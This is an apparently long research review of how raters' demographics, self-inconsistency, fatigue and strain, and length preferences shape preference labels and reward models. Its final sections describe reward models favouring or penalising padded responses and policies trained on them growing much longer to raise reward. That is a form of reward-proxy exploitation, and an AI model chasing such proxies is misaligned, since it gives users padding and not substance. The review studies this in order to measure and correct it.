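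Black raters labeled this conversation "unsafe" at a rate 34 percentage points higher than White raters did. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 7 to 60 points, and the conversation is probably not typical, because the researchers picked it as an illustration. It still shows how much the choice of raters can affect the label on a single item. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. The chance that a majority of five raters would label this one "unsafe" is 25% at the White raters' rate and 83% at the Black raters' rate.

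DICES is unusually good for comparing groups of raters. For the smaller of its two datasets, Aroyo and colleagues recruited Americans to fill twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. Everyone rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. Even with this diverse crowd, the majority disagreed with the company's safety experts, who write the rating guidelines, on 34% of the conversations. In almost all of those, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts may have known the rules better, or the crowd may have had a higher threshold for harm.

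### Preferences for chatbot responses

In the studies of toxicity and safety, people rated one text at a time. PRISM is closer to the data reward models learn from, because its raters scored competing responses to the same prompt.

Li and colleagues tested whether the importance that PRISM's participants gave in a survey to qualities such as creativity and safety varied with nine attributes, including age and religion. They found some differences for every attribute, and the largest were by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants gave more weight to creativity, which Li and colleagues attribute to cultural tradition, though they didn't test this explanation. The survey answers may not predict labels well, because Kirk and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with participants' ratings of the same qualities in actual conversations. But Li and colleagues still found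 group differences when they repeated their tests on those conversation ratings, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the survey.

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 chatbots by participants' preferences. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because a regional sample could easily differ from the whole by chance, even if preferences didn't vary by region. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, preferences were spread fairly evenly across the top ten models.

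Another experiment in the same paper tested who would gain or lose from the choice of raters. The researchers drew panels of participants, let each panel pick the chatbot it rated highest, and checked how highly other people rated that chatbot. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 White Americans tended to pick chatbots that the American sample as a whole rated higher, but that left non-White participants worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-White panel. Even the most popular chatbot, shown beside three others, was the first choice only 45% of the time, so no panel could have pleased everyone.

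### How much demographics explain

Groups of raters can differ clearly on average even when group membership does little to predict any one rater's labels. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White workers 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black worker would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White worker about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation in these ratings (it would have been about 2% if the groups had been equal in size), while workers' racist beliefs accounted for 26%.

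The same limit applies to the lynching-tree conversation, even though the gap there was large. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White raters would be right 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for the Black raters and "not unsafe" for the White ones raises this to 67%, which is still wrong for one rater in three. A developer who adds a single Black rater to a team therefore can't count on getting the view that most Black raters held.

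Homan and colleagues studied how much demographics explain safety ratings, using 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. But the first model already had a separate adjustment for each rater, which absorbs every lasting trait of that person, including the effects of age and race. The one-point increase therefore doesn't show how much demographics explain.

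In the same analysis, the figure for demographics and collection phase together, without the individual adjustments, is 28%. This is probably too high for demographics alone, because the largest differences in the data were between phases, which used mostly different raters, and the third phase also used different conversations. The share due to demographics could be anywhere from very little to about a quarter.

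With the other traits held constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating. A developer who looked only at race or only at gender would miss both patterns. But the 54% estimate is based on very few people, because the category that seems to cover East Asians contained only 24 raters, men and women together. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, though its text and one of its captions give opposite directions for the effect.

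Nationality doesn't determine a person's preferences either. Separately from Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The responses were written to vary on two scales, from religious and traditional values to secular ones, and from security to self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. A pool with raters from all five countries could therefore still miss much of the variety within each.

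Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Such stand-ins can be weak for individuals but still useful for checking that a pool of raters hasn't left out a whole group. For predicting labels, though, Sap and colleagues' results suggest asking raters about the relevant beliefs.

### Why different labels may not mean a different reward

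None of these studies compared reward models trained on labels from different groups. Li and colleagues found that public reward models agree with some groups more than others, but that comparison doesn't show whether the raters caused the gap. Sap and colleagues ran a small check on Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the check didn't show that it came from Perspective's training labels.

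A reward model also can't learn a preference from labels if the responses gave raters no way to express it. Zhang and colleagues had language models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, generating each one independently. Only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional, so a rater with traditional values would mostly have been choosing among secular responses.

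They then tested how this affects training. They replaced the human raters with a language model that always chose the response closer to one given value, such as tradition. When the responses were written in the usual way, these labels barely changed the trained models. When a single model was instead told to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values, fine-tuned models beat their original versions on the chosen value about 70–90% of the time. The experiments didn't involve a reward model fitted to preference pairs, but the same limit should apply to one, because a rater's preference for a feature, such as a secular outlook, has no effect on the reward when both responses have it equally.

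## Fatigue, strain and inconsistency within the same rater

Comparing groups of raters makes most sense if each person's labels are stable, but few studies check this. *Who and What?* (2026), which relates raters' traits to their labels for offensive language, acknowledges that it ignores how often raters agree with themselves and the order in which they saw the texts. If raters often contradict themselves, some of the disagreement between them comes from the moment of judging rather than from who they are.

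### Asking the same rater twice

The most direct test of a rater's consistency is to show them the same preference pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%.

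A rater with a real preference can match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. If the rater picks the favoured response 80% of the time, then ignoring ties, two independent choices match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2$, which is 68%. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of inconsistency.

Raters were least consistent with themselves when they had marked one response as only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. A developer who reduces every rating to a win or a loss, as early RLHF developers did, gives the less reliable choices the same weight as the more reliable ones.

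InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they matched their own earlier ratings only slightly more often than that, most of their disagreement came from individuals rating inconsistently rather than from lasting differences between people. The tasks and raters differ too much to tell whether this was the case.

How consistently a rater scores also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, but a one-point change on a preference scale could turn a slight preference into a tie.

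### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a conflict whenever the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

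Some of these conflicts are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 in PRISM involved identical responses, and only 44 of those involved responses from the same chatbot. In most of the 71 others, the rater had scored different answers to the same prompt and may have liked one more. An appendix to the paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. That larger set may include the competing responses that PRISM's raters scored side by side, which they were supposed to tell apart.

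The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered just three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful and should score higher. The appendix's definitions and percentages imply that in about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the rater did score that prompt higher. The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. On those, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. This estimate still depends on one researcher's judgement that the prompts were equivalent.

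One of those pairs concerned a nuclear reactor. A rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all raters, the first wording averaged 80 and the second 65. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. On that pair, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only a point because the shifts went in both directions. Pooling raters mostly cancels out that kind of scatter, but it doesn't remove the difference in the reactor averages, which could end up in a trained model.

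### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are the cleanest cases because the rater, prompt, response and chatbot were all the same. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were often only weakly correlated.

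They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, where the rater has relevant values but works out an answer on the spot, based on what comes to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have documented this widely. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. In PRISM, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and the chatbot declined to take sides. One rater scored that reply at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

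Of the remaining five, four looked like mistakes. In one of these, the chatbot just repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 once and 1 another time. In the fifth, the rater had a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The distinction affects how a developer should use the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be defensible. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because a non-attitude contains no information about values.

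The classification is less certain than the counts make it look, because the researchers inferred each conflict's cause from its content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar phrases as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. These conflicts may have arisen because PRISM's raters scored competing responses together, so an ordinary greeting could look good beside a worse one and poor beside a better one. The researchers examined only conflicts, so the 25 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

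Random scores for greetings would do little harm to a reward model. Non-attitudes would bias it if raters without an opinion followed the same rule, such as picking the longer response. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether raters do this.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Inconsistency may push harm ratings down. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters also flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

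But this analysis measures consistency differently, without repeated ratings. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers divided the variation in scores within the theme by the variation they would expect from a random selection of the same rater's scores. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 90, while another gives 90 to a request for a stranger's home address and 10 to a question about where a chief executive went to college. Other things equal, the second rater counts as less consistent and has the lower average, though that rater may have read the prompts more carefully. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from the measure itself.

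The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Any change of raters would flip some prompts near the cut-off, so the result shows that a five-person verdict can depend on who is drawn, but not that the excluded raters were wrong.

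Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters by background. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. In the same statistical model, the variance between themes was more than four times the variance between raters (0.036 against 0.008). Developers would probably learn more by looking for the themes on which raters are inconsistent than by looking for inconsistent raters.

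Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the conflicts, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and depend on the content and wording. They also address the objection that a better statistical model could absorb the inconsistency, for instance by estimating a separate noise level for each rater. They answer that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, which a single noise level per rater can't provide, and that the noise leans towards leniency. The first point seems right to the extent that anyone can tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, but the second relies on the questionable consistency measure.

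They also acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They estimate that measuring the inconsistency by repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling project.

### Fatigue during a session or a project

In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one crowd worker said that a hate-speech label could depend on "my mood that day". Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, but could keep going on other tasks. These accounts make it plausible that fatigue affects labels, but they don't show how large the effect is.

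Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Their average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which can be a sign of labelling without paying attention. This trend was clear in two of the three students.

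The longer runs are weak evidence of autopilot. Randomly ordering the labels in the finished dataset would produce an average run of about 1.6, so the late runs were only slightly longer than expected by chance. Speed didn't explain the fall in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

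The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three students' labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day passed. The later batches had the longest delays, and two of them overlapped with tests or end-of-semester preparation, so the study can't separate tiredness from scheduling or academic pressure. Students who label a tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together and talking, although the researchers say the students worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels.

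Fatigue creates a bias only if it shifts raters' choices in a consistent direction. If tired raters just choose more at random, agreement falls and the gaps in the fitted reward shrink, but the gaps keep their direction.

An older experiment gives a hint of such a shift. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of a task that involved labeling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In one version, raters judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language. They called 54.4% of the tweets offensive, compared with 59.0% among raters who made the two passes in the opposite order.

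This could be an effect of question order and not of fatigue. Two other versions help to separate these explanations, because raters answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next. In those versions, the order made almost no difference to the offensive-language labels (58.8% when that question came second and 58.5% when it came first). The drop therefore appeared only when the question came after a whole pass through the tweets, as it would if tired raters flagged less. But hate-speech labels fell by similar amounts in both designs, by 1.4 points when that question came second for each tweet and by 1.7 points when it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue only as a "potential explanation" for a different result, and they didn't measure it.

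They also trained classifiers on the labels from each version. The version that put both questions on one screen produced the lowest rates of both labels, and the classifiers trained on it agreed least with the others when predicting offensive language. Task design can therefore affect a trained model. But the classifiers trained on offensive-language labels from raters who may have been tired agreed with those from the remaining three versions about as well as those three agreed with one another, so any effect of fatigue on the labels was too small to stand out in this comparison.

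The items a rater has just seen can affect the next rating, even when the rater isn't tired. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones. Each rater in that project saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect should mostly average out, but it wouldn't if every rater saw them in the same order.

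One study of preference labels, Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that label quality fell by 0.08 per hour of work when raters chose between two responses, and by 0.03 when they used the paper's own method of sliders for support and opposition. The paper never defines quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 per hour would add up to nearly two-thirds of the scale over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. Each method had only five raters, so the difference between methods could come from the raters themselves. Du trained preference models on the labels from each method but didn't compare early labels with late ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of fatigue.

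Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how rater fatigue affects a trained reward model. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) comes close, but it assumes that fatigue worsens performance by 2% or 4%, and it trains classifiers, not reward models, on tasks such as predicting wine quality. A direct test would have the same raters judge comparable sets of preference pairs when fresh and when tired, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the models' scores.

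### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained distress come to prefer responses that comfort immediately, validate the user's feelings without conditions, and delay any advice. The same rater would then be more likely to pick the warm reply to the panicking presenter when strained than on a better day. A reward model trained on many such choices would give extra credit for comfort.

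Raters who also label violent or abusive material could carry strain from that work into comparing chatbot responses. The comparisons themselves could also cause strain when the prompts concern suicide or abuse. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses, and none showing that strain changed the labels behind any particular model.

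They support the predicted direction with research on how people use their feelings as information and seek closeness when distressed. That research makes the prediction plausible, but strained raters might instead become impatient and prefer blunt replies. The crowd worker who blamed mood for some hate-speech labels described being less sympathetic on a bad day.

The hypothesis has five testable predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires individual raters' histories, which companies don't release. The other four concern the finished chatbots:

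- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions. If a company had simply trained for a friendly tone, warmth should rise about equally everywhere.
- Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts and least on neutral ones.
- Affected chatbots should spend more of a reply validating a distressed user, relative to suggesting resources or next steps.
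- When a message is borderline between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots should lean towards support.

Finding these patterns wouldn't show that strain caused them. A company might want its chatbot to be especially comforting to people in distress, and could produce the same patterns through its instructions to raters or its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation).

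So far this is a proposal without data, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't reported running their planned pilot study. The pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, a public model, on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of comforting language are reliable. It can't test the effect of strain on human raters, because GPT‑4o supplied the preference ratings for new comparisons in that model's training. To test that effect, the researchers suggest experiments that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

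## Response length

Length is the easiest spurious cue to measure, because a program can count words. It is harder to decide how much of a preference for longer responses is bias, since a longer response may also contain more of what the user asked for.

### How often raters choose the longer response

In most datasets, raters only mildly favour longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred response was the longer one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. The figure was 59.6% for technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes stood in for raters' choices.

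Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred responses were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and about 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The difference in HH-RLHF is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation because response lengths there vary so widely.

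*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot evaluation in several languages, found that human raters' preference for the longer response grew with the difference in length, up to a difference of about 100 words. Beyond that the preference weakened, perhaps because the longest responses contained gibberish in languages that the chatbots handled poorly. Language models acting as judges also preferred longer responses, only slightly less than the human raters did.

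*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) again found a consistent but modest relationship between length and preference, too weak to separate chosen responses from rejected ones by length alone.

### How much of the preference longer responses deserve

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the high win rates of longer responses to the greater amount of information they contain. That explanation mainly concerns language models acting as judges. It is plausible for people too, but it won't cover every case. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses in pairwise comparisons on clinical cases were systematically longer, often without being better on the criteria that matter for safety.

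In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a preference was associated with length. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents, such as client emails and deal checklists, at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. When 51 lawyers compared the documents, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The higher-quality documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality document in some pairs to reverse which was longer. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs.

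They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. For example, suppose the better document was originally longer and won 67% of the time, 17 points above chance. Length would account for about 11 of those points and everything else for about 6. After the swap, length would count against the better document, so the lawyers would choose it only about 45% of the time.

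Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias. Legal documents are often better when they cover unusual cases and fine distinctions, which takes space, so a longer regenerated document may also cover more. The 66% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the length bias than as an estimate of it. Some bias is still likely, because the lawyers took a median of under two minutes per comparison and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, may have saved time by using shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

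### Early reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD datasets, starting each from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They had a language model write eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because some prompts call for longer answers.

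| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred | Correlation of length and score | Correlation after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Automatic generation | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for length, but the reward model trained on their choices had the highest correlation between score and length. This can happen because correlation measures how consistently scores follow length, not how much length adds to them. A reward model that could detect only length would fit the WebGPT labels by scoring the longer answer only about 0.23 higher. Its scores would still follow length very closely, because nothing else would affect them. The actual WebGPT model was not far from this. It predicted 61.5% of raters' choices, compared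 with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues also found signs that the reward models exaggerated the raters' preference for longer responses. They tracked how confidently each model ranked its training pairs. The models had almost no confidence on most pairs. When they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always scored the longer response higher although raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easier for a network to detect than quality, so a small number of easily ranked pairs may have had a large influence on the scores.

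To remove the length bias, the researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer response won as often as it lost. This removed the correlation for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. Part of that loss is unavoidable because longer responses also win more often in the test labels, so a model that ignores length matches fewer of them. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, so removing length bias from the data doesn't guarantee removing it from the reward model.

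A different remedy worked better on RLCD. The researchers added pairs in which a response to the right prompt was preferred to a good response to some other prompt. These pairs train the reward model to score relevance, which can't be judged from length. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

RLCD also suggests that not every length bias comes from raters. No person chose between its responses. A language model wrote the preferred ones under normal or favourable instructions and the rejected ones under instructions to be unhelpful. Yet the longer response was the preferred one more often in RLCD than in the human comparisons.

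Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. When they scored 4,000 outputs from a tuned language model, the scores rose strongly with length. They suggest that raters' liking for longer sentences is one cause, though the preferred responses in that dataset were only slightly longer. To reduce the effect, they trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one and gave the small model deliberately corrupted text. It could learn crude patterns such as length but little about meaning, which left the main model to learn the rest. They then discarded the small model, and the main model's scores varied less with length. Neither the correlation nor its reduction shows how much of the preference for length was undeserved, because the outputs also differed in content.

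Policies trained on such rewards wrote much longer responses. The average output of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy grew from 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to 230. To measure how much of the reward gain was due to length, the researchers compared outputs of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained for WebGPT, compared with 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because output lengths before and after training overlapped little. In a run with three times the KL penalty, where they overlapped more, 15% remained.

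In one study, researchers replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost matching the 58% for the learned reward. Language models simulating human raters made these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. That can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive. If so, rewarding length alone can improve content, within limits.

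Park and colleagues found a similar increase with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Answers were longer when the KL weight was lower, as expected from the calculation in which a 60% preference for the longer answer led the policy to write it 98% of the time.

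### Newer reward models and padded answers

By 2026, some reward models made the opposite mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems, where responses can be checked against an answer key. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and took one correct and one incorrect solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping the answer. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before rewriting and 477 after, and the incorrect ones averaged 184.

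Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against both versions of the correct one. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Correct solution preferred when short | Correct solution preferred when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
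| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model, released in 2023, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It therefore scored 83.7% by preferring long text, which happened to be the right answer. The four newer models could recognise correct solutions but became less accurate when those solutions were padded. Padding removed most of AllenAI-Llama-8B's advantage over guessing.

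Fein and colleagues think this is an overcorrection by the developers of the newer models, who curated their training data to remove a preference for verbose responses. This seems plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it doesn't include versions of the same reward models trained on uncurated data. There are other possible causes. Incorrect solutions in this test were slightly longer than correct ones before any padding. If the same is true of the mathematics in preference datasets, a reward model could learn that long solutions tend to be wrong even if nobody tried to correct for length. The rewriting may also have made some solutions worse, since a fairly small model did it and the paper describes checking only the original solutions for correctness.

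On RewardBench 2, a collection of varied prompts for testing reward models, all five models gave higher scores to longer responses on average, so the newer ones do not seem to penalize length in general. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so differences between the prompts may explain some of the correlation. Among 64 responses to the same open-ended prompt, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer models.

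Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 also came from responses to the same prompt, so the bias looks much weaker now. Part of the drop seems to come from the change in prompts and responses, because even the old DeBERTa model scored far below 0.55 on the newer test.

The human contribution to the newer models' scores is also unclear. Skywork's developers describe their data curation as "human-AI synergy", so a penalty for padding could have come from people, from AI labels or from the filtering. The three Skywork models share a training process, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

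### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction changes the reward model's internal representation and requires no retraining. Just before a reward model produces a score, it has reduced the prompt and response to a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct solutions and over short correct solutions, then subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling to length one, the difference is a direction $p$ that points from short towards padded. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

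$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the list has only two numbers, $p$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the final layer computes the score as the first number plus half the second. A short response with $h = (2, 1)$ scores 2.5. Padding the response moves $h$ three units along $p$, to $(3.8, 3.4)$, and raises the score to 5.5. The correction turns both lists into $(0.8, -0.6)$, so both responses score 0.5.

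With a final layer of this kind, the correction amounts to subtracting a multiple of the padding measurement $p \cdot h$ from the original score. The multiple is positive if the reward model favours padding and negative if it penalises padding. The same procedure can therefore lower the DeBERTa model's scores for long solutions and raise the newer models' scores for them, without anyone specifying the direction of the bias.

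The correction mostly worked on the mathematics problems. The difference in accuracy between short and padded solutions fell from 25 points to 6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 14 to 3 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement on padded solutions was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model dropped to about 46% on both kinds of solution, which confirms that its apparent accuracy on padded solutions had come from their length.

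The correction reduced general accuracy only slightly, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest losses, about two points. But the correction didn't reduce length bias outside mathematics in every model. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as undoing an overcorrection, though it also means that a model that already scored longer responses higher came to do so more consistently. The correction uses a direction learned from padded arithmetic, which may not represent the same thing in other kinds of text, such as letters or recipes.

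For open-ended prompts, the researchers therefore computed a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of such prompts. This reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. They also tested an earlier method, which estimates a single relationship between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. That method reduced the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 but left a within-prompt correlation of 0.12. Only the within-prompt correlation matters when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt.

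The practical benefit was small for the newer models. When each reward model chose among 64 attempts at a mathematics problem, the correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that came from DeBERTa, and no newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. These were ordinary attempts without deliberate padding, and length had little to do with the newer models' scores for them in the first place. The penalty for padding would matter more for a policy that produced long but correct solutions. (Correcting one bias can also strengthen another during training, which is a separate problem.)

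### Separating length from content

If some of the preference for longer responses is justified, a reward model shouldn't ignore length altogether. Fein and colleagues accept this, and ask only that length not affect the score when correctness is the same, and especially that it not make an incorrect answer score higher than a correct one. That standard works for arithmetic, but most responses can't be sorted into correct and incorrect.

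A more general test would use three responses to each prompt: a short one, one with the same information padded to twice the length, and one as long as the padded response but with more relevant information. Comparing the padded response with the short one would test for a preference for length, and comparing it with the more informative one would test for a preference for information at equal length.

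Suppose that raters choose the padded response over the short one 55% of the time (log-odds of 0.20), and the informative response over the padded one 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.85). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these log-odds add to 1.05, so raters should choose the informative response over the short one 74% of the time. A dataset containing only that last comparison would show a strong preference for the longer response, but length itself would account for only about a fifth of that preference in log-odds.

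A reward model trained on those raters' labels would then score the same responses. If it scores the padded response 0.20 above the short one, it has reproduced the raters' preference for length. A gap of 0.60 would mean that two-thirds of its preference came from other sources, such as the base model or the tendency to rely on easy features. A negative gap would be a length penalty like the one Fein and colleagues found in mathematics. Because reward models use different scales, it would also help to compare this gap with the one between the informative and padded responses.

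Each existing experiment covers part of this test. Yang and colleagues varied which document was longer and asked human experts to choose, but they didn't hold the information fixed. Fein and colleagues held the correct answer fixed but tested only reward models. Without human choices on the same responses, we can't tell from their results whether a reward model learned its preference for or against padding from its raters.

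It would be hard to write padding that adds nothing. A math solution rewritten to explain every step has the same answer as the short one, but a struggling student might learn more from it, while someone who only wants to check the result would find it worse. Whether a preference for the longer solution is a bias therefore depends on what the raters were told to judge.

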